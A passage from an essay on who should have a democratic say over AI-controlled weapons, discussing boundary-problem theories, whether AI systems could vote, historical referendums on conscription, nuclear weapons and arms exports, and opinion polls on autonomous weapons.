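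The principle is vague until someone defines "affected". Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether any interest counts or only especially significant ones, and whether a decision must actually, probably or only possibly affect them. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the "actually" version is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends on who decides. Suppose B's voters take part and defeat the measure. No interceptor will then fire over B without human approval, so the measure never affects B's people, which means they had no right to vote on it. Goodin therefore includes everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome of any possible ballot question, which is practically everyone in the world.

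The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a well-known objection. If four men want to marry the same woman, her decision will affect all of them deeply, but none of them is entitled to a vote on it. Defenders reply that the principle applies only within the limits of individual rights. David Miller gives a harder case in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*, a collection edited by Bowman (2022). When several firms bid for a government contract, their employees may have a great deal at stake, yet hardly anyone thinks the employees should help choose the winner. Miller concludes that people can usually demand that a decision-maker give their interests due consideration. In his view, they should sometimes also get a hearing, but they should get a vote only in a narrow range of cases.

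Miller adds that having a vote may not protect the people who hold it. If support in A were 70 percent instead of 60, a joint vote of A and B would pass the measure with 53.1 percent. The debris would still fall on B, and B's people would have taken part in the vote that approved it. In this example, votes protect them only if support in A is below about 65 percent.

Another difficulty is that each decision affects a different set of people, so each would need its own electorate. Song expects that politics would then become a permanent quarrel over who was affected. Ian Shapiro, who defends the principle, points out that courts already determine who harmed whom when they award damages. But a court examines a single accident after it happens, while A would have to predict where debris might fall over several years. Arrhenius has a better reply, that the principle can serve as an ideal for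 judging institutions without being applied to every vote. For example, a permanent joint commission for the border airspace would come closer to the ideal than A's parliament does, and its membership would not change with every decision.

### Everyone whom the decision binds

Under the all-subjected principle, people should have a say in the decisions that bind or coerce them, not in every decision that affects their interests. Miller finds this more plausible because people who must obey someone else's rules are at risk of domination, and a vote gives them some protection.

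The principle has two versions. Arash Abizadeh defends the version based on coercion. Coercion overrides a person's will with someone else's, so he thinks the coercer must justify it to her through a political process she can take part in. He applies this to border controls, which threaten force against foreigners, and concludes that foreigners should have a say in them. The other version, based on authority, would give a say to everyone a government claims must obey its commands.

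Neither version works well for the air-defence system. Debris falls on the villagers in B, but A does not command them to do anything or threaten to punish them. If A announces that it will fire on any unidentified aircraft that crosses a certain line, however, it is threatening pilots from B and C in order to control where they fly. The coercion version would therefore seem to give the pilots a vote and leave out the villagers, who surely have at least as good a claim. A defender could stretch "coercion" to cover imposing a deadly risk, but the principle would then differ little from the all-affected one.

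Valentini objects to both versions. If a stranger insists on entering her apartment, the police may force him to stay out without first giving him a vote. A teacher has authority over her pupils even if they have no say in setting the exam. The usual reply is that people can reasonably disagree about some rights, unlike the right to keep strangers out of one's home, and that people who will be coerced in the name of those disputed rights should help define them. Valentini doubts that voting preserves anyone's autonomy in such a case, because the outvoted minority must still submit to a view of its rights that it rejects. She accepts that a vote can express equal status, but treats this as one value among several.

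The principle doesn't keep the electorate small either. American law forbids anyone, of any nationality, to steal on American soil, on pain of punishment. Valentini argues that she is subject to that command even while she is in Europe, just as a British resident who would never steal is subject to British criminal law.

### Votes weighted by stake

If a decision affects people to very different degrees, their votes could carry different weights. Brighouse and Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that power should be proportional to people's stakes in a decision. Having a stake means more than feeling strongly about the issue. Under this proposal, people should have equal votes when their stakes are roughly equal, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey think is a reasonable assumption about citizens in important elections. Some institutions already roughly follow this idea. Fung and Gray give the example of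 parent-teacher associations, which are open to a school's parents and teachers but usually not to the rest of the neighbourhood.

If each vote in B counts for half, the measure passes with 51.9 percent. The result changes when B's votes are worth two thirds of A's, so the dispute over the electorate becomes a dispute over how much weight B's votes should have. A's government would argue that missiles could kill thousands of its people while debris might kill a few of B's. B's government would answer that its people bear the risk of a system that defends somebody else. It is hard to imagine measuring stakes precisely enough to tell a weight of 0.6 from one of 0.7, yet the measure passes at 0.6 and fails at 0.7.

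Song notes that Brighouse and Fleurbaey need a theory of justice to say what counts as a stake, and that the people whose votes are being weighted may not share it. Weighting votes by stakes can also be more radical than giving everyone an equal vote. In her example, an American trade decision matters more to many Latin Americans than to most Americans, so the Latin Americans should have the greater say. Likewise, a villager in B who lives under the interception zone might deserve a heavier vote than someone on A's far coast, whom neither missiles nor debris can reach. If stakes count across the border, they should arguably count within A too. Dahl worried that people who paid more tax might claim more votes by the same logic.

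Christiano avoids all this by arguing that the citizens of a modern state share a common world in which their stakes are roughly equal. This may be true of a general election, where gains on one issue offset losses on another, but it is less plausible for a vote on a single weapon.

### Whether any general principle exists

After rejecting the all-affected, all-subjected and affinity principles, Valentini concludes that no general principle determines who should decide. She thinks philosophers went wrong by treating democracy as an ultimate value and then asking which electorate was most democratic. In her view, democracy is a family of institutions that are justified, when they are, by other values such as equality, security and stability. So who should decide depends on which values are at stake in a given practice and on what is feasible.

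She illustrates this with two votes of 2016. As an Italian living in Britain, she could not vote in either the referendum on leaving the European Union or the American presidential election. She felt more wronged by her exclusion from the referendum, even though she thought the American election mattered more to her interests. One reason, she says, is that Britain could easily have let long-term European residents vote, whereas no existing system could have included everyone the American election affected. The other is that Britain was changing the terms on which those residents had moved there. She concedes that this second reason is debatable, because every member state had always been free to leave.

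Her approach also takes account of past commitments between A and B, which a count of votes and stakes misses. Suppose B gave up its air defences years ago under a treaty in which A promised to keep its weapons out of B's airspace. B's people would then have a special complaint about being left out of a vote to break that promise, even if the debris was unlikely to hurt anyone.

The drawback is that someone has to weigh the values in each case, and in A that would probably be the government, which wants the measure to pass. With no fixed principle to constrain it, the government could call a joint vote with B unfeasible. Valentini convincingly explains why every principle has counterexamples, but A would still need a rule that its own government could not bend.

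### Whether the people a weapon is aimed at should vote

State C is the hardest case. In 1989 Dahl asked on what grounds anyone could deny a voice to foreigners who are subject to American foreign and military policy. Taken literally, the all-affected principle would include the people a weapon is aimed at, since few decisions could affect them more. But a populous aggressor could then disarm a smaller neighbour by outvoting it. C has more voters than A and B together. Even if every voter in A supported the measure, it would receive only 12.5 million of 36 million votes, or 34.7 percent.

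The natural objection is that nobody needs an attacker's permission to defend herself. The reasoning in Valentini's example of the stranger at the door seems to apply to war as well. If A may shoot down a missile headed for its capital, the people who launched it have no right to vote on whether A may do so.

However, this assumes that C is the attacker. A would adopt its rule in peacetime, and governments tend to call their own weapons defensive. A good shield might make it safer for A to strike first, because C could no longer retaliate effectively. Some of C's people, such as airline passengers, also threaten nobody. So the objection rules out C's claim to vote on whether A may defend itself, but C's people may still have a claim to some other kind of protection.

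Song reports Miller's suggestion that people whom a foreign government is liable to coerce could send representatives to address its legislature before it decides. C's aviation authority could explain to A's parliament how C's airliners identify themselves and what happens when their transponders fail. This would take little effort from A and might prevent a disaster, but A could listen and still change nothing. Song thinks such a hearing falls short of what the coercion principle requires, because the people subject to coercion should at least have an equal say in what form their participation takes.

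Another option is a veto over specific harms. B might be able to forbid interceptions above its towns but not the system itself. Such a veto would protect B's people better than a share of a joint vote, because it would work even if A's voters were unanimous. But B might sell its consent for an unreasonable price, or C might pressure B into leaving a gap in the shield. If C also had a veto, it could prevent A from defending itself, unless the veto covered only harms that defence does not require, such as firing on civilian aircraft.

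Rights that no vote can remove would avoid the bargaining. Carens (2024), in *Membership within and beyond Borders*, argues that asking who should have a say is not enough, because some options should be "off the table" whoever decides. He is writing about temporary migrant workers, who might agree to give up basic rights to be admitted, and he observes that desperate people will agree to almost anything. The law of armed conflict already prohibits deliberate attacks on civilians, but a right not to be a target does not settle how much risk of accidental harm A may impose, which is much of what the vote is about. B's people have a strong claim to share in that decision, since they threaten nobody and would bear the risk. C's people have a good claim to be heard on it, but a weak claim to a vote that could leave A undefended.

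### A world electorate, and states as its substitute

Some AI systems could affect far more people than an interceptor battery. Fung and Gray begin with a novel by Neal Stephenson in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. The climate improves in some countries and worsens in others, and people outside the United States have no democratic way to influence him. Under the all-affected principle, everyone in the world should have a say. A company is in a similar position if it trains an AI model that can help users anywhere design weapons. Himmelreich makes the same point as a criticism of democratising AI, arguing that software crosses borders so easily that the society living under AI is the whole world.

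Song argues against a world state. She cites Kant's fear that a single world government would become a soulless despotism, and adds that a powerful state could use it to dominate the others while appearing legitimate. She also thinks people would have little reason to take part if each had one vote among billions. The evidence on the effects of size is less clear. Studies find the highest turnout in very small countries such as Malta, but turnout differs mainly between those countries and all the others, which suggests that a large electorate might lose little turnout by growing larger. One statistical analysis found that larger countries score better on two common measures of democracy. Song replies that one of those measures rates Switzerland as fully democratic from the 1840s, long before Swiss women could vote.

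But a world electorate would not have to decide everything. Miller separates who takes part in a decision from where and to whom it applies, and from which issues the body may decide. A world electorate might decide only whether anyone may build AI systems above a certain level of capability, or whether software may ever launch a nuclear weapon. A and B would still decide about A's interceptors. This would address some of the fear of despotism, but states would still have to carry out the electorate's decisions, and the most powerful ones could refuse.

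Goodin and Abizadeh both think the electorate has no borders in principle, but in practice they recommend layers of international law and institutions on top of existing states. Governments would then mostly act for their people, and how well they could do this would depend on the voting rule. Suppose A and B each cast a single bloc of votes in proportion to their electorates. A casts 10 million in favour and B casts 6 million against, so the measure passes with 62.5 percent, even though 53.1 percent of the two countries' voters oppose it. This happens because A's bloc counts its 4 million opponents as votes in favour. If each state has one vote instead, A and B are tied, and with C the measure loses by two to one.

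If C's rulers never faced an election, their vote would also be poor evidence of what C's people want. Where decisions require unanimity, as in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, one government can block what all the others support. But the parties to an agreement between states control the weapons, so they can carry it out. Such an agreement is for now the closest workable substitute for a world electorate, though it has a much weaker claim to be democratic.

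### Children and future people

A's 10 million voters do not include its children, although a missile would kill them too. The all-affected principle covers children because they have interests whether or not they can vote. Carens notes that states make infants citizens at birth even though infants cannot take part in decisions, and he explains this by the expectation that they will go on belonging to the community. People can therefore be members before they can vote, and adults have to act for them until then. A might give parents an extra vote for each child, but a parent could use it to vote for her own opinion twice. In Bowman's collection, Axel Gosseries considers whether to address the imbalance between generations by counting elderly people's votes for less, and concludes that the arguments for this face serious and perhaps insurmountable objections.

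People who do not exist yet are harder to include. In the same collection, Arrhenius considers giving them "guardian angels", representatives who would vote in their interests. He finds that some versions of the all-affected principle then lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. A principle about fair influence might turn into a theory of what to do in this way because future people could outnumber the living many times over, so their guardians would win every vote. A decision about nuclear weapons might also determine how many future people there will be, and so change the size of its own electorate.

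In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö denies there is a problem, because he thinks nobody can affect people who will live several generations from now. A common argument for this view is that a major decision changes who meets whom and therefore who is born, so no particular person in the distant future is better or worse off because of it. Tännsjö welcomes this conclusion, since it means the all-affected principle does not require the impossible. But it is hard to believe that people born into a poisoned country would have no interest in the decision that poisoned it.

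Excluding future people from the electorate hardly matters for A's rule on interceptors, as long as the rule expires after a few years and the next electorate can refuse to renew it. They have a much stronger claim to be counted when a decision is irreversible, as developing a very powerful AI system might be.

### AI systems as voters

In Bowman's collection, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg ask whether AI systems could belong to the electorate. They set out conditions that any member would have to meet, without assuming that democracy is only for humans.

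The first condition is relational, requiring that a decision affect or bind the candidate. Existing AI systems easily meet it. Regulations affect how people use them, and they are organised towards goals, so in a thin sense they have interests that a decision can help or frustrate. But viruses also have interests in that sense, and this does not give them a claim to vote.

Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg therefore add patiency, which means having interests that deserve political concern for one's own sake. A stricter version would require the ability to form and pursue a plan of life, but it would imply that young children's interests do not matter. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg prefer a version that requires only conscious experience, which would include many animals. They hold that existing AI systems do not meet it. There is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine, so an official registering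 voters would have to guess whether an AI system met the condition.

Agency is the remaining condition, and it has several parts. A candidate may need legal personality, which is easy to obtain because the law can confer it on almost anything. Some rivers in India and New Zealand have had it. A candidate may also need to be able to comply with the law. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg cite a study of self-driving cars and Dutch traffic law, which found compliance difficult because the rules conflict and are vaguely worded. They wrote in 2022, before the current generation of language models, and this obstacle has probably shrunk the most since then. The most demanding requirement is the ability to judge whether an authority is legitimate, which calls for moral reasoning. They doubt that AI systems will ever meet it, though they do not rule it out.

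They argue that a member of the electorate needs both patiency and agency. A machine that could suffer but not reason about politics would be like an animal, whose interests humans should consider but which cannot vote. A machine that reasoned well about politics but experienced nothing might make an excellent adviser, but it would have no interests to protect with a vote. A's air-defence software has no claim to a vote on either ground, even if it identifies aircraft accurately.

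Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have pointed out that anyone with enough hardware can copy a digital mind, so if each copy has a vote, copying multiplies votes. This problem would remain even if an AI system met every condition. In A, 6 million people support the measure and 4 million oppose it. A company could defeat the measure by making just over 2 million copies of its qualifying system, if that system opposed it. Human populations also grow, but slowly, and parents cannot count on their children to agree with them.

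A democracy could give all the copies of an AI system a single vote between them, but the copies might soon have different experiences and come to disagree, and each would then have the same claim to a vote as any other individual. It could cap the total number of votes that AI systems hold, but those systems would then no longer count as the equals of human voters. Or it could limit copying by law, but someone would have to decide how many new voters to allow. If the existing voters decided that, they would be choosing the future electorate, and Whelan's regress would begin again.

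## What happened when voters were asked about war and weapons

Electorates have voted on conscription, nuclear weapons, fighter aircraft and arms exports. These votes give some evidence about how voters use such power and whether governments respect the results.

### Proposals for a vote on war

The Marquis de Condorcet, author of the jury theorem, suggested in 1793 that citizens should have to consent before their country goes to war. Immanuel Kant gave the classic argument for this two years later in "Perpetual Peace". He argued that people who would have to fight the war, pay for it and repair the damage will hesitate to start one, whereas a monarch can go to war without giving up a single banquet or hunt. But Kant expected citizens to consent through representatives, and he regarded direct democracy as a kind of despotism, so his argument supports a vote in parliament at least as well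 as a referendum. No country has held a referendum on whether to go to war.

The United States came closest to putting war to a popular vote in the 1930s. Louis Ludlow, a Democratic congressman from Indiana, introduced a constitutional amendment several times between 1935 and 1940. A declaration of war by Congress would have taken effect only after a majority confirmed it in a national referendum. Congress could also have put the question to voters if it saw a national crisis. The ballot would have read, "Shall the United States declare war on ________?" Congress could have skipped the vote after an invasion of the United States or its territories and an attack on the citizens living there. A second section would have required the president to take over private war factories during a war and pay their owners at most 4 percent of the taxable value a year, presumably so that nobody would profit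 from a yes vote.

Ludlow's supporters argued that the people who would have to fight and die should decide whether to go to war. In a Gallup poll of September 1935, 75 percent of Americans agreed with the amendment. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who usually opposed foreign wars, compared it to making the fire brigade wait for a town meeting. The comparison was a little unfair, since the amendment made an exception for an attack on the United States. The journalist Walter Lippmann had a better objection. He thought the amendment would make it impossible to prevent a war by diplomacy, and that the country would then have to fight a total war at the worst possible moment. President Franklin Roosevelt similarly wrote to the House that other nations would feel free to violate American rights. Voters' endorsement might make a threat more believable, but a president could hardly organise a referendum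 in the middle of a crisis.

In December 1937 Japanese aircraft sank an American gunboat, the *Panay*, on the Yangtze River in China. Many Americans wanted to stay out of Asia rather than retaliate, and enough members of the House signed a petition to force Ludlow's amendment out of committee. On 10 January 1938 the House voted 209 to 188 against taking it up, so it never voted on the amendment itself, which would have needed two thirds of both chambers. Public support for the amendment was still 68 percent that month but fell to 51 percent after Germany invaded Poland in 1939.

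Ludlow wanted voters to control something close to deployment, the decision to send the armed forces against a named country, but his wording covered only declarations of war. Congress has not declared war since 1942, so presidents could have fought in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq without asking voters. Lawyers could also have argued about whether an air raid such as the one on Pearl Harbor counted as an invasion.

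### Conscription in Australia

Australians voted twice during the First World War on conscription, though not on whether to fight. In 1916 the government could already compel men to serve inside Australia, but it relied on volunteers for the war in Europe and the Middle East. Prime Minister Billy Hughes asked voters for the power to send conscripts overseas, and on 28 October 51.6 percent said no. He tried again on 20 December 1917, with a question about reinforcing the army abroad that did not mention compulsion, and 53.8 percent said no.

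Both votes were about a general rule on whom the state could force to fight and where. Neither was legally binding. By the second vote Hughes had a majority in both houses of parliament and could have passed a conscription law anyway, but he had promised voters not to do so without asking them. He kept the promise, and Australia sent no conscripts overseas in that war. Later governments did not treat the result as permanent. Parliament let conscripts serve in part of the Pacific from 1943, and conscripts fought in Vietnam in the 1960s, both without a referendum.

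The result only loosely fits Kant's prediction that people who bear the burdens of war will be cautious about it. Many of the voters were women or older men who could not be conscripted. In 1916 a majority of the soldiers who voted, all of them volunteers who already knew the war's toll, supported conscription.

### Two Swiss votes on nuclear weapons

Most of the other cases come from Switzerland, because its citizens can force a national vote by collecting signatures. A popular initiative puts a proposed constitutional amendment to a binding vote. The amendment passes only if a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons (the Swiss states) accept it.

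In 1958 the Swiss government declared that its army should have the most effective weapons available, including nuclear ones. A new peace movement responded with an initiative to ban nuclear weapons. Voters rejected the ban on 1 April 1962 by 537,138 to 286,895, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Message du Conseil fédéral à l'Assemblée fédérale concernant le résultat* (1962). The ban received 34.8 percent of the vote on a turnout of 55.6 percent.

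A second initiative, from the Social Democrats, was already pending. Bolliger (2010), in *Das Volk überlässt den Entscheid über die atomare Bewaffnung dem Parlament*, explains that the proposed ban had split the party, whose right wing publicly opposed it. As a compromise, a special congress in October 1958 opposed the ban but launched an initiative to require a popular vote on any decision to equip the army with nuclear weapons of any kind, which left open whether Switzerland should have them. On 26 May 1963 voters rejected this initiative too, by 451,238 to 274,061, as the Swiss Federal Council's *Rapport du Conseil fédéral à l'Assemblée fédérale concernant le résultat* (1963) records. It received 37.8 percent of the vote on a turnout of 48.8 percent.

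The voters, all of them men because Swiss women could not yet vote nationally, had declined the power to decide on nuclear weapons and left it with parliament. During the campaign the Social Democrats argued that letting citizens vote on secondary questions but not on this one betrayed the meaning of democracy. They added that politicians often followed the army's leaders and experts uncritically, a complaint similar to Robert Dahl's about guardians. Their opponents asked voters to trust the politicians, arguing that the people could not decide military matters fast enough and that nobody could fully inform them without giving away secrets.

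The Swiss National Council's *Ausrüstung der schweizerischen Armee mit Atomwaffen* (1962) records how supporters of a popular vote had answered the same objections in parliament that December. On secrecy, they said that the people would decide only the question of principle, which depended more on publicly known facts than on confidential ones. On speed, they said that a country buys nuclear weapons either in normal times, when the purchase takes years anyway, or in an emergency, when the government has emergency powers. Hayoz, who presented the case against, called the second reply not quite honest, because supporters were championing the people's right to decide while planning to bypass them. He also expected small nuclear weapons to become normal army equipment before long, which would leave no reason to treat them differently from artillery. In committee, the chairman broke an 11–11 tie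 in favour of asking the government to study a compromise, an optional referendum on a first nuclear purchase. The committee then rejected the compromise by 12 to 11.

Many voters in 1963 probably treated the vote as a repeat of the one in 1962, so the result does not prove that people would rather leave such decisions to their representatives. Bolliger points out that fewer people voted yes than in 1962, even though the proposal was milder. The yes vote fell by about 13,000 and the no vote by about 86,000, so the share in favour rose mainly because the opposition shrank. The regional pattern was almost the same, with strong support in French-speaking Switzerland and strong opposition in the German-speaking part. The peace movement campaigned on the dangers of the bomb again, and opponents accused the initiative's backers of still wanting to keep Switzerland non-nuclear.

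The Social Democrats had filed their petition on 24 July 1959, 46 months before the vote. Organising the ballot accounted for only part of that time. The Swiss Federal Council explained that the law required the authorities to handle initiatives in the order they were filed, and a ban would have made the second proposal pointless. After the ban failed, the government took until June to publish its position, and parliament took until March 1963 to recommend rejection. The vote followed 11 weeks later. A state that wanted faster votes on weapons could shorten most of this process, but it would leave less time for argument.

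Neither result required any action, because voters had left the law as it was. Parliament never used the power it kept, and Switzerland joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons in 1977. The Swiss may vote on the subject again. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss government rejects initiative that champions anti-nuclear weapons treaty*, an alliance of left-leaning parties and other organisations has petitioned for Switzerland to join the treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright. The government opposes the initiative as purely symbolic.

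### Fighter aircraft and arms exports

In 2014 opponents of a Swiss plan to buy 22 Gripen fighters from Sweden forced a referendum on the law that would have paid for them. On 18 May, 53.4 percent of voters rejected the law, and the government dropped the purchase. This is the clearest case in this section of an electorate stopping a weapon, because the vote was on whether to acquire a system and the result was binding.

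Six years later the government tried again, this time asking voters to approve up to 6 billion francs for new fighters without naming the aircraft. On 27 September 2020, 50.2 percent agreed. Fewer than 10,000 ballots separated the two sides, as the Taipei Times (2020) reported, and the government still had to decide which jets to buy and how many. In 2021 it chose the American F-35. Opponents collected signatures for an initiative against that choice, but the government signed the contract in September 2022, before anyone could vote on it. The purchase was within the terms of the 2020 question, but that question gave voters no way to support new aircraft while opposing the F-35.

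Votes on arms exports concern general rules about who may buy weapons and on what conditions. Swissinfo reported that 68.2 percent of Swiss voters rejected a complete export ban in 2009, the third such defeat since 1972. In November 2020, voters rejected an initiative to ban the financing of arms manufacturers. The ban would have covered shares as well as loans and applied to pension funds and the national bank, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Popular Initiative 'For a ban on financing war material manufacturers'*.

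The prospect of a vote has also changed the rules, even though no vote was held. Swissinfo's *Soll die Schweiz Waffenexporte erleichtern?* describes how parliament passed a stricter law of its own in response to an initiative against exports to countries in civil war. From 2022 that law stopped the government from making exceptions to the ban on exports to countries at war, and the campaigners withdrew their initiative. After Russia then invaded Ukraine, Switzerland refused to let countries that had bought Swiss ammunition pass it on to Ukraine. *Schweizer stimmen für Lockerung der Waffenexporte* (Hirt, Revill and Farge, 2026) reports that Germany shut Swiss firms out of arms contracts and that Denmark and the Netherlands cancelled orders.

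Parliament relaxed the law in December 2025, and opponents needed 50,000 signatures to force a referendum. The official count was 58,767 valid signatures, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Referendum gegen die Änderung vom 19. Dezember 2025 des Bundesgesetzes* (2026), although Swissinfo put the number at 75,000. On 29 November 2026, 54.3 percent of voters approved the new law. Turnout was 48 percent, almost the same as in 1963.

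The law lets the government approve exports to 36 mostly Western countries even when they are at war, if neutrality and Switzerland's own interests permit. Buyers no longer always have to promise not to pass the weapons on, but the amendment to the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Bundesgesetz über das Kriegsmaterial* (2026) lets the government demand that promise for reasons of foreign policy, neutrality or security. Supplies to Ukraine remain forbidden. In Fakti.bg's *Switzerland approves freer arms exports*, the analyst Lukas Golder calls the law a "quick fix" that gives the government more freedom to act, while the Swiss president promises to use it "with restraint". The result is binding, but voters mostly approved giving the government discretion, so it will be hard to tell whether the government has disobeyed them.

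Two months earlier, voters had rejected an initiative to write strict neutrality into the constitution, which would have barred Switzerland from cooperating with military alliances unless it was under attack or an attack was imminent. Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026) reports that 70.1 percent of voters and every canton opposed it. The two results are consistent, since both left the government room to work with Western partners. Voters could also judge arms exports apart from other issues, because fireworks, pensions and taxes were separate questions on the same day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* (2026).

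### The American votes on a nuclear freeze

The United States has no national referendum, so in 1982 campaigners against the nuclear arms race put their proposal on state and local ballots. They wanted a freeze, an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

The wording varied between states. Wisconsin voted first, on 14 September. Ballotpedia's *Wisconsin International Nuclear Weapons Reduction Negotiations Advisory Question (September 1982)* records that the question asked whether a state official should tell the president and Congress that the people wanted the government to "work vigorously" for a mutual, verified moratorium and reduction. It passed with 75.8 percent. California's Proposition 12, which called for an immediate halt that both sides could verify, passed with only 52.3 percent, according to *Nuclear Weapons.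 Initiative Statute* (1982). The gap cannot be attributed to a difference in opinion alone, because California's text was more urgent and President Ronald Reagan had warned in his home state in July that a freeze would expose the country to nuclear blackmail.

The freeze passed in November in California, Massachusetts, Michigan, Montana, New Jersey, North Dakota, Oregon and Rhode Island. Arizona rejected it, with 41 percent in favour when almost all the votes had been counted. Jagoda (1982), in *Nuclear freeze referendum OK'd in eight states*, puts the average vote where it passed at 60 percent to 40, relying partly on the campaign's own news release.

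Accounts of these votes put the number of states that approved the freeze at either eight or nine. Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, shows that both are right, since eight of nine states approved it in November and Wisconsin had done so in September. The local figures do not fully agree. Wittner counts 37 cities and counties with a freeze on the ballot, of which three rejected it, while Jagoda counted 29 that approved it in the first days after the vote. Wittner estimates that the ballots covered about a third of the American electorate.

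The voters had no power to authorise anything, so the result was not the "clear and unprecedented mandate" that the campaign's leaders called it. The only duty California's measure imposed was to write a letter. When someone objected that nuclear policy belonged to experts, the campaign's coordinator in Nebraska replied that experts had been in charge for 37 years and the world now had 50,000 nuclear weapons. That is a fair criticism of the experts' record, but it does not show that a freeze would have worked.

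Reagan did not act on the votes for a freeze. His administration had organised officials from the Pentagon, the State Department and the CIA to campaign against it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in the spring of 1983, but the Senate defeated a similar one. The Democrats supported a freeze in the 1984 presidential election and lost. The United States never negotiated a freeze with the Soviet Union under Reagan.

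Wittner argues that the movement still succeeded, because Reagan softened his language and later negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev, and by the early 1990s both countries were reducing their arsenals. Political pressure probably did matter, since Reagan's security adviser said the administration had regarded the movement as a threat to its weapons programme in Congress. But Reagan first declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" in April 1982, before any state had voted, and the large agreements came only after Gorbachev took power in 1985. The movement also held mass protests and lobbied Congress, and nobody can separate the effect of the ballots from the rest.

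### How far a few cases can go

None of these electorates was consistently warlike or peaceful. Australians refused their government conscripts and the Swiss refused theirs a fighter, but the Swiss also kept the nuclear option open and relaxed their export law. The Swiss votes do show a pattern when set beside the government's advice:

| Swiss vote | In favour | Government's advice | Did voters follow it? |
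|---|---|---|---|
| Ban nuclear weapons, 1962 | 34.8% | No | Yes |
| Popular vote on any nuclear armament, 1963 | 37.8% | No | Yes |
| Ban arms exports, 2009 | 31.8% | No | Yes |
| Pay for Gripen fighters, 2014 | 46.6% | Yes | No |
| Pay for new fighters, 2020 | 50.2% | Yes | Yes |
| Ban financing of arms makers, 2020 | about 42% | No | Yes |
| Strict neutrality, September 2026 | 29.9% | No | Yes |
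| Relax arms exports, November 2026 | 54.3% | Yes | Yes |

Voters followed the government seven times out of eight, but this is weak evidence for the criticism that referendums mostly approve what officials wanted anyway. Swiss voters reject about nine in ten popular initiatives on any subject, so the five defeated initiatives are little evidence of how voters view weapons in particular. The count also leaves out the influence a possible vote has beforehand. A government may avoid unpopular proposals, or parliament may change the law before the vote takes place, as it did with exports to countries in civil war.

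The cases are also few and unrepresentative. They come from three rich democracies, and most are from Switzerland, which is neutral and has not fought a foreign war since 1815. Swiss voters are used to referendums, and their government expects to obey the results. A country that held its first binding vote during a war might behave quite differently. The cases also exclude secret programmes, because campaigners can petition only about weapons they know of.

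No electorate in these cases decided how a weapon should operate once it was in use. The Swiss voted on whether to pay for fighter jets, not on when a pilot may fire. The closest precedents for State A's question about human approval are the votes on conscripts and exports, which asked much simpler questions. State A would also have to hold its vote without knowing whether its people would follow the government's advice, as the Swiss usually have, or reject it, as the Australians did twice.

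## What surveys show about AI, weapons and nuclear strikes

Pollsters have asked people whether a weapon should be allowed to fire without human approval, a question that none of those electorates voted on. A survey could give State A's government a rough idea of how its people would vote, and it would cost much less than a referendum. But the answers depend a good deal on the wording, and campaigners have paid for several of the best-known polls.

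### Whether software may fire by itself

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey that the polling firm Ipsos ran in January 2026. It covered 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers registered their hypotheses beforehand, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards.

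Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. Three were not lethal: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. Two involved lethal force but left the decision to people: identifying targets for air strikes and suggesting attack options during combat. The last was a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

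People in all nine countries liked that last use least, but they did not reject military AI in general. The best predictor of support across the six uses was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by hawkish views on military force. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for the fully autonomous weapon. To the researchers' surprise, people who saw more danger in AI were also more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought it would be too risky for their country to go without it. A government therefore can't assume that voters who fear AI will oppose AI weapons.

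The survey left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have lived with such weapons in wartime. The autonomous weapon it describes also destroys "enemy units", which suggests soldiers. People might view a shield that shoots at missiles, like State A's, more favorably.

American polls have found similar views. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), paid for by the technology policy think tank ITIF, polled 1,976 adults on 25 February 2026. Seventy-nine percent said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, as did 81 percent of Democrats and 81 percent of Republicans. Only 21 percent wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49 percent supported researching them without deploying them and 13 percent opposed even the research.

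### How the wording changes the answer

Two questions from Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) show how unstable such figures can be. Morning Consult put both questions to the same 2,200 American adults from 6 to 8 March. The sponsor is an advocacy group that favours limits on military AI. Its president had also just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, according to Rocco's *New Poll* (2026).

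Nearly three quarters of respondents supported requiring a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system could kill someone, and about 13 percent were opposed. Respondents were also asked whether such weapons should "ever" be free to choose for themselves when to kill someone in war, with no person having the final say. Twenty-nine percent agreed and 57 percent disagreed.

Anyone who thinks a human must always approve should also think that a weapon may never decide alone. Yet 29 percent were willing to let the weapon decide, more than twice the 13 percent who opposed human approval. Supporters and opponents of State A's system would each quote the figure that favors their side. The word "ever" may explain some of the gap, since a person could want human approval as the normal rule but make an exception for a massive missile attack. Some respondents may also have misread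 the second question, which calls for a yes or no but offered degrees of agreement and disagreement.

Support for AI weapons can overtake opposition when a survey question mentions a rival. In an older Brookings survey of adult internet users, 30 percent thought AI technologies should be developed for warfare and 39 percent did not. When the question added that adversaries were already developing them, 45 percent were in favour and 25 percent against. Neither wording produced majority support. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a similar shift in a poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit. Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons by 48 percent to 39, until they were asked to suppose that another country was working on them.

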